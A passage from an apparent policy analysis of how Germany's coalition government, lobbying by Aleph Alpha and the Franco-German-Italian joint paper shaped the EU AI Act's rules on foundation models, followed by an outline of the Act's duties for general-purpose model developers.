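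Buschmann's ministry was most visible in a different dispute, over facial recognition. When the committee met on 15 November, the ministry's official spoke mainly about this subject. The government wanted to ban identifying people in public places in real time, but to let police search recordings afterwards in a particular investigation. Committee members spent more time questioning officials about this distinction than about foundation models.

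The opposition Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) thought that this division of labour had reduced Germany's influence. In a 2023 Bundestag motion, they blamed disagreement among all three governing parties for Wissing's failure to shape the Act. Their spokesman Reinhard Brandl told Wissing on 13 December that he liked the minister's views on the Act but saw no sign of them in the negotiations. Wissing replied that the ministries had agreed their position early and that Germany had presented a single, clear position in Brussels the week before. The evidence supports Wissing on foundation models, since the government had asked for almost exactly what he wanted.

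### How the coalition settled its line

The committee had debated foundation models on 8 November, ten days before the joint paper. The opposition party Die Linke wanted the government to press for classifying all of them as high-risk systems. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), which contains the minutes, shows that the governing parties were far apart on the alternatives.

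Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP said that companies would stop developing such models in Europe if Die Linke had its way. He preferred the G7 code, and he thanked Anna Christmann of the economy ministry for a German position paper that addressed the danger of overregulation. Tabea Rößner of the Greens also rejected a blanket classification, but she wanted a balanced and flexible rule. She praised proposals from the Greens in the European Parliament to grade duties by risk, as the EU's law on online platforms does. Parsa Marvi of the SPD wanted the Act to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted training data, as the Parliament had demanded.

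Every party except Die Linke voted against the motion, which was the strictest option. The vote did not amount to support for codes of conduct without initial sanctions, which neither the SPD nor the Green speaker had requested. With the joint paper, Habeck's ministry went further in opposing binding rules than his own party's spokeswoman in the committee, and further still than the Greens in the European Parliament.

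Funke-Kaiser's thanks also show that Germany had a position on foundation models by 8 November, so the joint paper of 18 November made an existing policy public and probably hardened it. In *Deutschland will Basis-Modelle wie ChatGPT nicht regulieren*, an article for a German digital rights news site, Köver likewise reports that the three countries had declared their opposition before a negotiating session on 10 November.

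The ministers had different reasons to agree. Wissing favoured lighter rules because they fitted his party's general view of regulation. He welcomed the joint paper, saying Germany had to regulate applications, not technology, if it wanted to play in the top league of AI. Habeck saw lighter rules as a way to help an industry his ministry was promoting. Köver concluded that the quarrelsome coalition was united whenever the domestic AI industry was at stake.

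### Aleph Alpha's case and its access

The domestic developer ministers had in mind was Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said during a visit to the economy ministry that he saw no need to regulate the basic technology, only its uses, according to a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* report that Köver cites. The company made the same demand in lobbying papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained.

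Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing, 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In August the government invited the company's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, near Berlin, where he met all the ministers.

Larger businesses were making a similar case. Two Germans, Airbus chair René Obermann and investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, had helped Cédric O start the companies' open letter in June. Its German version, *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission* (2023), objected that the Parliament would regulate foundation models regardless of how people used them. On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main German and French industry federations had written to the negotiators to oppose two tiers of duties.

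The digital industry association Bitkom supported the joint paper, arguing that a model's size does not measure its risk and that a model's developer cannot foresee and prevent everything that other companies' applications might do. The second argument is a sound objection to a duty to prevent all harm, but a weaker one to a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

Germany's data protection authorities disagreed. In a statement of 29 November, their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2023), said that shifting legal responsibility one-sidedly to the last companies in the supply chain would be wrong for data protection and for the economy. Aleph Alpha sold to businesses and public authorities, so its customers would have been among those bearing this responsibility.

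Aleph Alpha most likely gave a German example and a simple formula to officials who already leaned against binding rules, rather than creating the German position. Habeck's officials were already looking for a role in AI in April, before the meetings that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The largest opposition party also leaned this way already. On 15 November Brandl told the committee that 73 percent of large models came from the United States and 15 percent from China. He thought it was better to ask how to get more models from Europe than how to regulate the few it had.

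### The money and what became of the company

On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than 500 million dollars (about 470 million euros). The investors included Bosch, the software company SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Habeck welcomed the news and said that the best regulation would be worth little if Europe had no AI companies of its own.

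German business media later reported that only about 110 million euros of this, a little under a quarter, was equity. Roughly 300 million was research funding from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a charity linked to the retailer, and the rest was mainly commitments to buy the company's services. This money could still pay for researchers and computers, but a foundation may have charitable or regional aims and a customer wants a product, while equity investors risk their money on a company's future value. The headline figure therefore overstated how much investors were willing to risk on a German rival to OpenAI.

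The heavier duties for large models would have been a remote concern for the company in any case. Its biggest model at the time, Luminous Supreme, had about 70 billion parameters. To reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the final AI Act, Aleph Alpha would have had to train it on

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 24 trillion tokens, about 50% more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The company could still object to the lighter duties for all models, or fear that the heavier ones would apply to it as it grew.

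In September 2024 Aleph Alpha's Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business model. By July 2025 the company had moved from frontier models to products for businesses, which included adapting other developers' models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*). It planned to sign the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice but not the one on systemic risk. It was still lobbying in July 2026, according to the German parliament's register of lobbyists. The entry, *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists uniform and unbureaucratic application of the AI Act among its aims, along with the interests of providers based in Germany.

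This history weakens the argument that Germany had to keep models free of binding rules to have a frontier developer. Aleph Alpha changed course before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Fear of future rules could have discouraged investors earlier, but Andrulis had called the final text "fine" after what he described as significant last-minute improvements. The more likely obstacles were the cost of keeping up with American companies and the difficulty of selling a weaker model. Aleph Alpha's failure to reach the frontier shows that lighter rules were not enough to produce the German champion that ministers wanted. But one company's failure does not prove that regulation is harmless, and Mistral kept competing.

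### The experts' letter of 28 November

On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in an open letter that people would see a weakened or failed AI Act as a "historic failure" if it did not cover foundation models (Bareis 2023, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). The warning was about reputation as much as safety, since Germany had supported the Act from the beginning and might now be remembered for wrecking it.

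Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, repeats a common objection that the joint paper would shift costs from model developers to the companies and public agencies that use their models. He also asks how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. This overstates the problem, because the three governments had suggested that a public body could check developers' documentation and that sanctions could follow repeated breaches. But a company could have ignored the code for the whole observation period without being fined, so his main point stands.

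The Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network representing 16,500 authors and translators, also protested, expressing dismay at Germany's "new stance" in its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*. German AI companies were less united than the joint paper suggests. On 30 November the German AI Association (2023), known in Germany as the KI Bundesverband, welcomed efforts to find a middle way between the three governments and the Parliament.

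The government had already answered similar criticism in the committee on 15 November. Joana Cotar, an independent member, raised Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were trying to torpedo the negotiations to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that the government wanted to finish the talks quickly and secure the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe. This was the government's position "and no other", according to the Bundestag. She thus rejected the charge of sabotage but not the suggestion that Germany was favouring European developers. She did not explain why this required exempting models, or how the government would deal with the dangers Bengio had in mind.

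Berlin did not change course after the letter. In the week before the final negotiations, ministers were still defending the joint line in Brussels.

### Why Berlin accepted the Act

EU negotiators agreed on 8 December to include binding duties for AI models. Wissing told the committee five days later that he wanted to see the written text first and would follow the process constructively "but not uncritically". He did not want Europe to become the world's most strictly regulated market, and said France and Italy thought much the same.

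Wissing's reservations mattered because Germany usually abstains in the Council when its ministries cannot agree, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against because it adds nothing to the required majority. He could therefore keep Germany from voting for the Act without persuading his coalition partners to oppose it. France, Germany and Italy had about 47 percent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block the Act. France and Italy alone had about 28 percent and would have needed at least two more countries with another 7 percent between them.

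By late January, even some critics of the Act worried that it would fail. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024) expressed "some astonishment" at the argument over Germany's approval. It disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but feared that failure could do more damage. With European elections due in June and a new Commission to follow, companies could face months of uncertainty about which rules would apply to their products.

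Wissing gave up his opposition to the AI Act on 30 January, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). He was isolated among his coalition partners, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act*. Buschmann, from Wissing's party, shared responsibility for the Act and publicly welcomed the result. Wissing called it a "workable compromise" and said, "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," according to Bloomberg Law's *Germany to back EU AI Act as digital ministry drops opposition*. He promised to use all available leeway when Germany applied the Act, especially to avoid regulating the same product twice.

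It was easier for Germany to agree because, although the Commission would supervise general-purpose models, Germany could still choose its national authorities and decide how much help to offer companies. Habeck made a similar promise on 2 February, when the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text. He said in a ministry statement (BMWK, 2024) that the Act let Europe use the potential of AI without losing sight of the risks, and that Germany would keep the new structures lean. Later that year, the ministry's academic advisers (Wissenschaftlicher Beirat beim BMWK, 2024) recommended interpreting the exceptions for open-source software and small companies generously. They also wanted the planned review of the Act to examine its effect on European providers' market share.

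By then, the negotiators had removed many of the duties Germany disliked, and the remaining duties for models fell most heavily on American companies. By refusing, Germany would have risked the whole law for a small further gain. Christmann had said in November that concluding the negotiations was the priority, and when the ministries had to choose, they put that ahead of winning more concessions.

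### The same demand by a different route

Macron argued against rules on models in his own speeches and received founders at the Élysée. Scholz met Aleph Alpha but left most of the public argument to Habeck and Wissing. Much of the German case appeared in committee minutes, position papers and short remarks by ministers, so it is easier to trace to particular ministries than to one person's conviction.

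German policy also depended on agreement among parties that wanted different things. They could all support the principle of regulating uses of AI, which gave the FDP lighter rules and Habeck an industrial policy, while the SPD and the Greens could still hope to get what they wanted from the rest of the Act. The principle no longer united them once they had to accept or reject a finished law. In France, no coalition partner could isolate the president, and his government resisted until the last days before the vote. Bertuzzi reports that Germany's decision to support the law shifted the balance decisively against France.

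### The Merz government

Friedrich Merz of the CDU became chancellor in May 2025, in a coalition with the SPD. He created the separate digital ministry that the previous government had decided against, so one minister could now speak on most AI questions.

His government has continued to ask for relief from the AI Act. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, Germany and France called for a one-year delay to the duties for high-risk uses, and the EU's 2026 amendments postponed many of them. In February 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to apply the Act in Germany. The KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) explains that the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications, will be the central authority and will advise start-ups. If a company asks to test an AI system in real conditions and receives no answer within 30 days, it may go ahead.

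These changes concern applications of AI, which German ministers had said in 2023 were the right thing to regulate. Merz's government has tried to delay and simplify those rules, and has newly become interested in the models themselves. In November 2023 a member of the committee asked whether Germany planned a testing institute like the British and American ones, and Daniela Kluckert of the digital ministry said it did not. In June 2026 the National Security Council decided to set one up. Pralle and colleagues see this as a shift towards building the state's ability to understand frontier models.

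The change probably came mainly because Claude Mythos had made the danger of cyberattacks concrete. Responsibility for the subject had also moved from a ministry that promoted industry to a council that handled security, whose members had less reason to treat a model mainly as a product.

German policy has since broadened further. Thomas Jarzombek, an opposition member of the digital committee in 2023 and now a junior minister at the digital ministry, has said the institute will take on more subjects and staff. Pralle and colleagues describe proposals for the institute to examine chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control. The ministry also wants it to assess the opportunities of advanced AI, much as the ministry's predecessors had wanted at Bletchley.

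Aleph Alpha's withdrawal from developing frontier models may have made the change easier, but a testing institute without legal powers would have burdened the company little. A proposal for stricter duties on models would be better evidence that Germany has given up its 2023 position, but Merz's government has not made one. It presents the institute as a scientific addition to the AI Act and leaves enforcement against frontier developers to the EU.

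## The EU negotiation over foundation models

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the EU rules on which Germany now relies in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain negotiated for the Council's 27 member states because it held the rotating six-month presidency in the second half of 2023. Its officials could offer the Parliament only what enough other governments would support. In November they lost that support for rules on foundation models, but the three institutions agreed on such rules four weeks later.

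### The Council's position of December 2022

Governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI in the Council since 2021. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how their drafts changed. Slovenia, which held the presidency late that year, wanted to leave general-purpose systems out of the Act. France took over in January 2022 and drafted the Act's first duties for general-purpose AI, extending some of the duties for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems that customers might put to such uses.

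On 6 December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT, the 27 governments agreed on a common position. The *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022) accepted that some requirements for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose ones, but left the Commission to work out how in secondary legislation, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Kutterer thinks this delay avoided a clash between governments whose views were moving apart. She also points out that a developer could escape the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

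### The Parliament's duties for every foundation model

The Parliament worked more slowly, which gave its members time to take ChatGPT into account. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the text, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The Parliament moved away from the idea and wrote a new Article 28b for foundation models instead. Members adopted it with the rest of their position on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

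Under Article 28b, a developer would have to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that built on the model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Bruegel adds that independent experts would help identify and reduce the risks, and that models would need suitable levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity. Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, would have to tell people that a machine had made the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

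These duties applied to every foundation model, whether a company sold access to it or published it as open source, according to CMS's *AI Act - Further provisions on high-risk AI systems and foundation models* (2023). The Parliament also raised the Act's general ceiling on fines to 40 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

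The Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models before anyone had built products on them, and to write the requirements into the Act itself. But its text would have given a university laboratory that released a small language model much the same duties as OpenAI, even though the laboratory's model was far less likely to cause large-scale harm.

### Two tiers, October 2023

At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested a way round this problem, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers of foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and some would have further duties, such as outside audits. The Spanish presidency turned the suggestion into a proposal for the next trilogue, on 24 October, and this became known as the tiered approach.

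The upper tier covered "very capable" models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand. Independent auditors would check these models regularly, and developers would need a strategy for reducing risks. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by the think tank The Future Society that about ten providers would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Gulf News reported that negotiators gave the plan preliminary backing because it addressed powerful models without overburdening start-ups.

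Accepting tiers required the Parliament to give up equal duties for all foundation models. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), an agreement nevertheless seemed likely after 24 October. On 5 November Spain circulated a draft that would require every developer to document what its model could and could not do and show that it complied with copyright law. Developers in the upper tier would also have to register their models in a public database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

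The negotiators still disagreed about who should define the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to define it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act, because the definition would determine which companies had the heavier duties. A definition in the Act would give companies more certainty, but officials could update secondary legislation more easily as models improved.

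### What the American companies asked for

Large American companies had been lobbying on these questions all year. Corporate Europe Observatory found that members of the Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and that 185 of them (67 percent) were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56 percent from 2019 to 2022. About one meeting in ten was with civil society. Members registered the most meetings, 67, in March, when Benifei and Tudorache proposed their high-risk category. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

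The figures for the Parliament come from data that Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, collected for the investigation on 12 October. The data covered 51,846 lobby meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or related-subjects field mentioned AI in any language. They used public information to sort the lobbyists into categories, and left the category blank when they found none.

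Others could repeat this method, but it misses meetings that members did not register or described only as "digital policy". It also does not record which side a visitor took. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) notes that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. The 67 percent figure therefore measures industry's access to members of the Parliament and cannot show how much of industry opposed the rules.

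The companies' own papers are better evidence of what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. In one, dated 11 September, Microsoft (2023) asked negotiators to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" in Article 28b with "identified risks". It argued that most risks depend on how a customer uses a model, which the developer cannot foresee.

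That is true of many uses, but the Parliament's wording already excluded risks that no reasonable developer could foresee. Bruegel gives the example of language bias in GPT-4, which OpenAI could expect because more than 60 percent of websites are in English. Microsoft's change would also have discouraged thorough testing, because the more risks a developer identified, the more it would have had to reduce.

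Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts. In August, the US government similarly proposed that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Google, Microsoft and Meta objected to the copyright disclosures, and Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions.

Microsoft and Google disagreed about tiers. On 13 October Microsoft asked for rules on only the most capable models. A few days later Google asked negotiators to reject the upper tier, which it compared to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. The comparison fits poorly, because the audits proposed for that tier were much closer to crash tests.

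Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside information, because the company's paper was dated before 17 October, when the press first reported the tiered approach. But Open Future had written publicly about the Commission's two-tier idea on 3 October, so Microsoft could have learned of it without a leak.

### The walkout of 10 November

On 10 November, the Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models because, Table.Media reported, the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. France and Germany, with Italy's support, had told the other governments that they opposed the planned rules. Kohn and van Neerven date the breakdown to a Council working group meeting on 9 November, so the governments may have raised their objections a day before the walkout.

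Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The two sides scheduled another technical meeting for the following Tuesday. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that by then several governments, including France's and Germany's, had opposed the tiers.

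Agence Europe, like Kohn and van Neerven, called the three governments' position a U-turn. The term is fair relative to the apparent agreement of October, but less so relative to the Council's formal position. In December 2022, governments had accepted duties only for general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, and they had never jointly agreed to regulate models regardless of their use. Spain had gone further than the governments it represented, and the three objected less than a month before the final trilogue.

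### The joint paper of 18 November

The governments of Italy, France and Germany put their alternative in writing on 18 November. They began by supporting the Act and thanking Spain for seeking a compromise, but they rejected the tiered approach outright. Their own plan had five parts:

- **Applications.** The Act would regulate the uses of AI. It could also cover general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as ChatGPT, but the foundation models inside them would come under codes of conduct.
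- **Codes of conduct.** Developers would commit themselves to transparency and to securing their models against abuse. The codes could follow the G7's principles and Article 69 of the draft Act.
- **Model cards.** For each model, the developer would publish a description of how it works, what it can do and where its limits lie. This could include the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming.
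- **Oversight.** An AI governance body could write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would make suspected violations public.
- **Sanctions.** There would be none at first. After an observation period, the EU could introduce them if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem.

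The governments did not say how long the observation period would last or how many breaches would justify sanctions. They also wanted an impact assessment before any sanctions. If the Act itself contained no power to impose fines, the Commission would probably have had to propose another law, and the AI Act had already taken two and a half years. The governments mentioned sanctions only for breaches of transparency, so a developer that honestly described a poorly secured model would not have faced any.

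France, Germany and Italy opposed tiers partly for a commercial reason. An earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, most of them American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three governments worried that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. A hospital might indeed prefer a supplier that had to meet stricter rules. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint that rules burden small companies most, since the joint paper would have had Mistral write the same model cards as Google.

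The governments also argued that rules for all foundation models would undermine the Act's risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how dangerous a use is. This is a reasonable objection to the Parliament's June text, but a weak one to a tiered system, which assigns heavier duties to the models most likely to cause large-scale harm.

### What "mandatory self-regulation" could mean

In their joint paper, the three governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The plan could fit either of two categories in the EU institutions' 2003 agreement on law-making. The agreement used "self-regulation" for guidelines that companies or other groups adopt among themselves, and "co-regulation" for arrangements in which a law sets the goal and leaves such groups to work out how to meet it.

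On one reading, developers could choose whether to sign a code but would have to follow it if they did. The press mostly understood the plan this way. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carried a Reuters report, described the commitments as voluntary but binding. EU consumer law already gives such promises some force, because a trader that claims to follow a code but breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it may be misleading consumers. But many customers for foundation models are businesses, which this rule does not protect, and a developer could avoid the commitments by not signing.

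The text is better read as proposing co-regulation, because the governments called the publication of model cards "the mandatory element of this self-regulation". The Act might have required every developer to publish a card and left the contents largely to the codes. Even without a fine, such a duty would have some value, because customers could insist on it in their contracts and a court might take a false model card into account in a dispute over damage.

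Critics thought the phrase contradictory. Bareis had asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it, and the reference to Article 69 strengthens his objection. The Commission wrote that article to encourage voluntary codes for uses of AI that were not high-risk, such as spam filters. The three governments wanted to apply it to models whose dangers they had called potentially catastrophic at Bletchley 17 days earlier. Their phrase makes sense if it means a legal duty to publish a model card, which would require developers to describe the risks found in a model but not to reduce them.

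### Appeals for binding rules

Many scientists and campaigners tried to keep binding rules in the Act. Stanford CRFM quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that exempting foundation models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public". On 29 November, Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, urged France, Germany and Italy not to undermine the Act and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one (ANSA, *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023).

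Start-ups cannot always correct flaws in the models they build on. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* therefore concludes that binding rules for the developers of those models would help European innovation, which the three governments also wanted to promote.

On 1 December the Stanford researchers offered their own compromise. All commercial developers would publish a report on each model, covering its data, computing power, abilities and risks, among other things. Models with a large effect on society would also undergo red-teaming and outside audits. The researchers assessed each basic duty and judged that most would have "minimal cost", because developers already record the information. They expected "some cost" for describing data sources, summarising the data, and explaining risks. Their estimates left out legal fees, so a start-up might reasonably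 have expected to pay more. But they also challenged developers who called the rules expensive to name the specific items that were too costly, which was a fair request.

### Three drafts in under three weeks

After the joint paper, Table.Media saw no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council for binding rules on models. The Parliament rejected the three governments' alternative. On 19 November the Commission presented a draft intended to keep the tiers but make them easier to accept. The draft dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished between general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems, as the joint paper had suggested. Developers would write model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would have further duties. Codes of practice would give guidance on how to comply. Kohn and van Neerven note that the draft did not mention sanctions.

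The Spanish presidency sent a revised version to the member states on 28 November. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency assured governments that the new text contained "only very limited obligations". A model would count as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and as having a wide reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer could show that it complied by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means. A new AI Office in the Commission would supervise the models. The presidency expected it to be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

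The text had changed again by 6 December, the day of the final trilogue. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a working draft from that day, shows concessions by both sides.

The largest change was to the compute threshold, which fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. At the chip rental prices used earlier, a final training run at the old threshold would cost 140 to 210 million dollars, ten times as much as one at the new threshold. No model then on the market is known to have used 10²⁶ operations, but the new threshold covered GPT-4. In return, the drafters removed the number of business users from the automatic criteria, and only developers in the upper tier would now have to evaluate their models by standard methods.

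The Parliament secured two more duties for models in the upper tier, adversarial testing and reports on energy consumption. It also gained influence over later changes to the thresholds. Under the Spanish draft, the Commission would have revised them through implementing acts, on which the member states' representatives vote. The new draft used delegated acts, to which the Parliament can also object. Developers of open-source models would have only the copyright duties unless their models posed a systemic risk.

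The drafters also explained what systemic risk meant, listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They took their wording on problems of control from the Bletchley Declaration.

### The agreement of 8 December

The trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models by early the next morning, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, but police use of AI then held them up. They finished around midnight on 8 December, which is why SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* dates the agreement to the 9th.

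Kutterer worked out the terms from a leaked draft of 7 December because no final text had been published. The table compares them with the two earlier positions.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are models themselves covered? | Yes, by legal duties | By codes of conduct, with the Act covering applications | Yes, by legal duties |
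| Are there tiers? | No, though generative models have extra duties | No | Yes, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks |
| Documentation | Technical documents and instructions | Model cards | Technical documents, and information for companies that build on the model |
| Reducing risks | All developers | No legal duty, but codes on security against abuse | Upper tier only |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help to manage risks | A governance body could check model cards | AI Office, advised by a scientific panel |
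| Copyright | Summary of protected training material for generative models | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and summary of training content for all models |
| Role of codes | No substitute for the legal duties | The main instrument | A way to show compliance with the legal duties |
| Enforcement | Fines under the Act | No sanctions at first | Binding from the start, with the AI Office in charge |

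The three governments lost on the principle they had stressed most, because the Act would regulate models as well as applications. They also had to accept tiers, but the basic documentation was close to what they had offered. It would include the number of parameters, the intended tasks and the results of evaluations, and both late drafts contained a note about letting developers use model cards. For a company such as Mistral, the main differences from the joint paper were the copyright duties and an authority's power to enforce the rules.

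The Parliament kept binding duties and extended the requirement to summarize training content to all general-purpose models. It gave up the duty to reduce risks for every model below the upper tier, which in 2023 meant nearly all of them. It also gave up the requirement for independent experts, as Microsoft had asked. This change matches a large company's request more clearly than any other, but that does not prove Microsoft caused it, since the three governments also wanted fewer duties. The same companies failed to remove the copyright disclosures, and Google failed to stop the upper tier.

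The tiers had been proposed before the three governments objected, so the Spanish draft of 5 November is the best measure of what their resistance achieved. That draft limited most developers to documentation and copyright duties. The December agreement did much the same, but dropped the compulsory audits for the most capable models. France and Germany had resisted to protect their own young companies, but the audits would have applied mainly to OpenAI, Google and their American competitors.

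## What the EU AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

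A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can become part of many other products, according to the legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

These words could leave the developer of a modest language model unsure whether it has any duties. In July 2025 the Commission therefore issued guidelines with a number in them. As a rule, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. That is a low bar. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, reaches it after

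10²³ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² tokens

or 2.4 trillion, less than a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much computation it took, because it is not general. But a smaller, more efficient version of a model that qualifies still counts, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

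According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that adapt someone else's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation that went into the original model. For Llama 3.1 that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far beyond the means of a start-up that wants to screen job applicants.

### Documentation, copyright and training data

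Article 53 contains four basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must provide it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for models. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, though it may protect its trade secrets.

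The other two duties concern training data. The developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, especially for respecting authors and publishers who have reserved their rights against automated copying of their work. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The AI Office's template requires developers to list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not every work, so a novelist may still not learn whether a developer used a particular book.

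Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
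| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

### Duties for models with systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, which may be long before training ends. The developer can contest the presumption, but only with arguments based on what the model can do.

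The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, computation, abilities and reach. One measure of reach is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Negotiators had dropped that figure from the automatic criteria in December 2023 but kept it in the annex.

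Article 55 then adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by standard, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against cyberattacks

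The Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and it sets no test that the model must pass. The developer judges for itself whether it has reduced the risks enough, and the AI Office can disagree afterwards.

### One model under two thresholds

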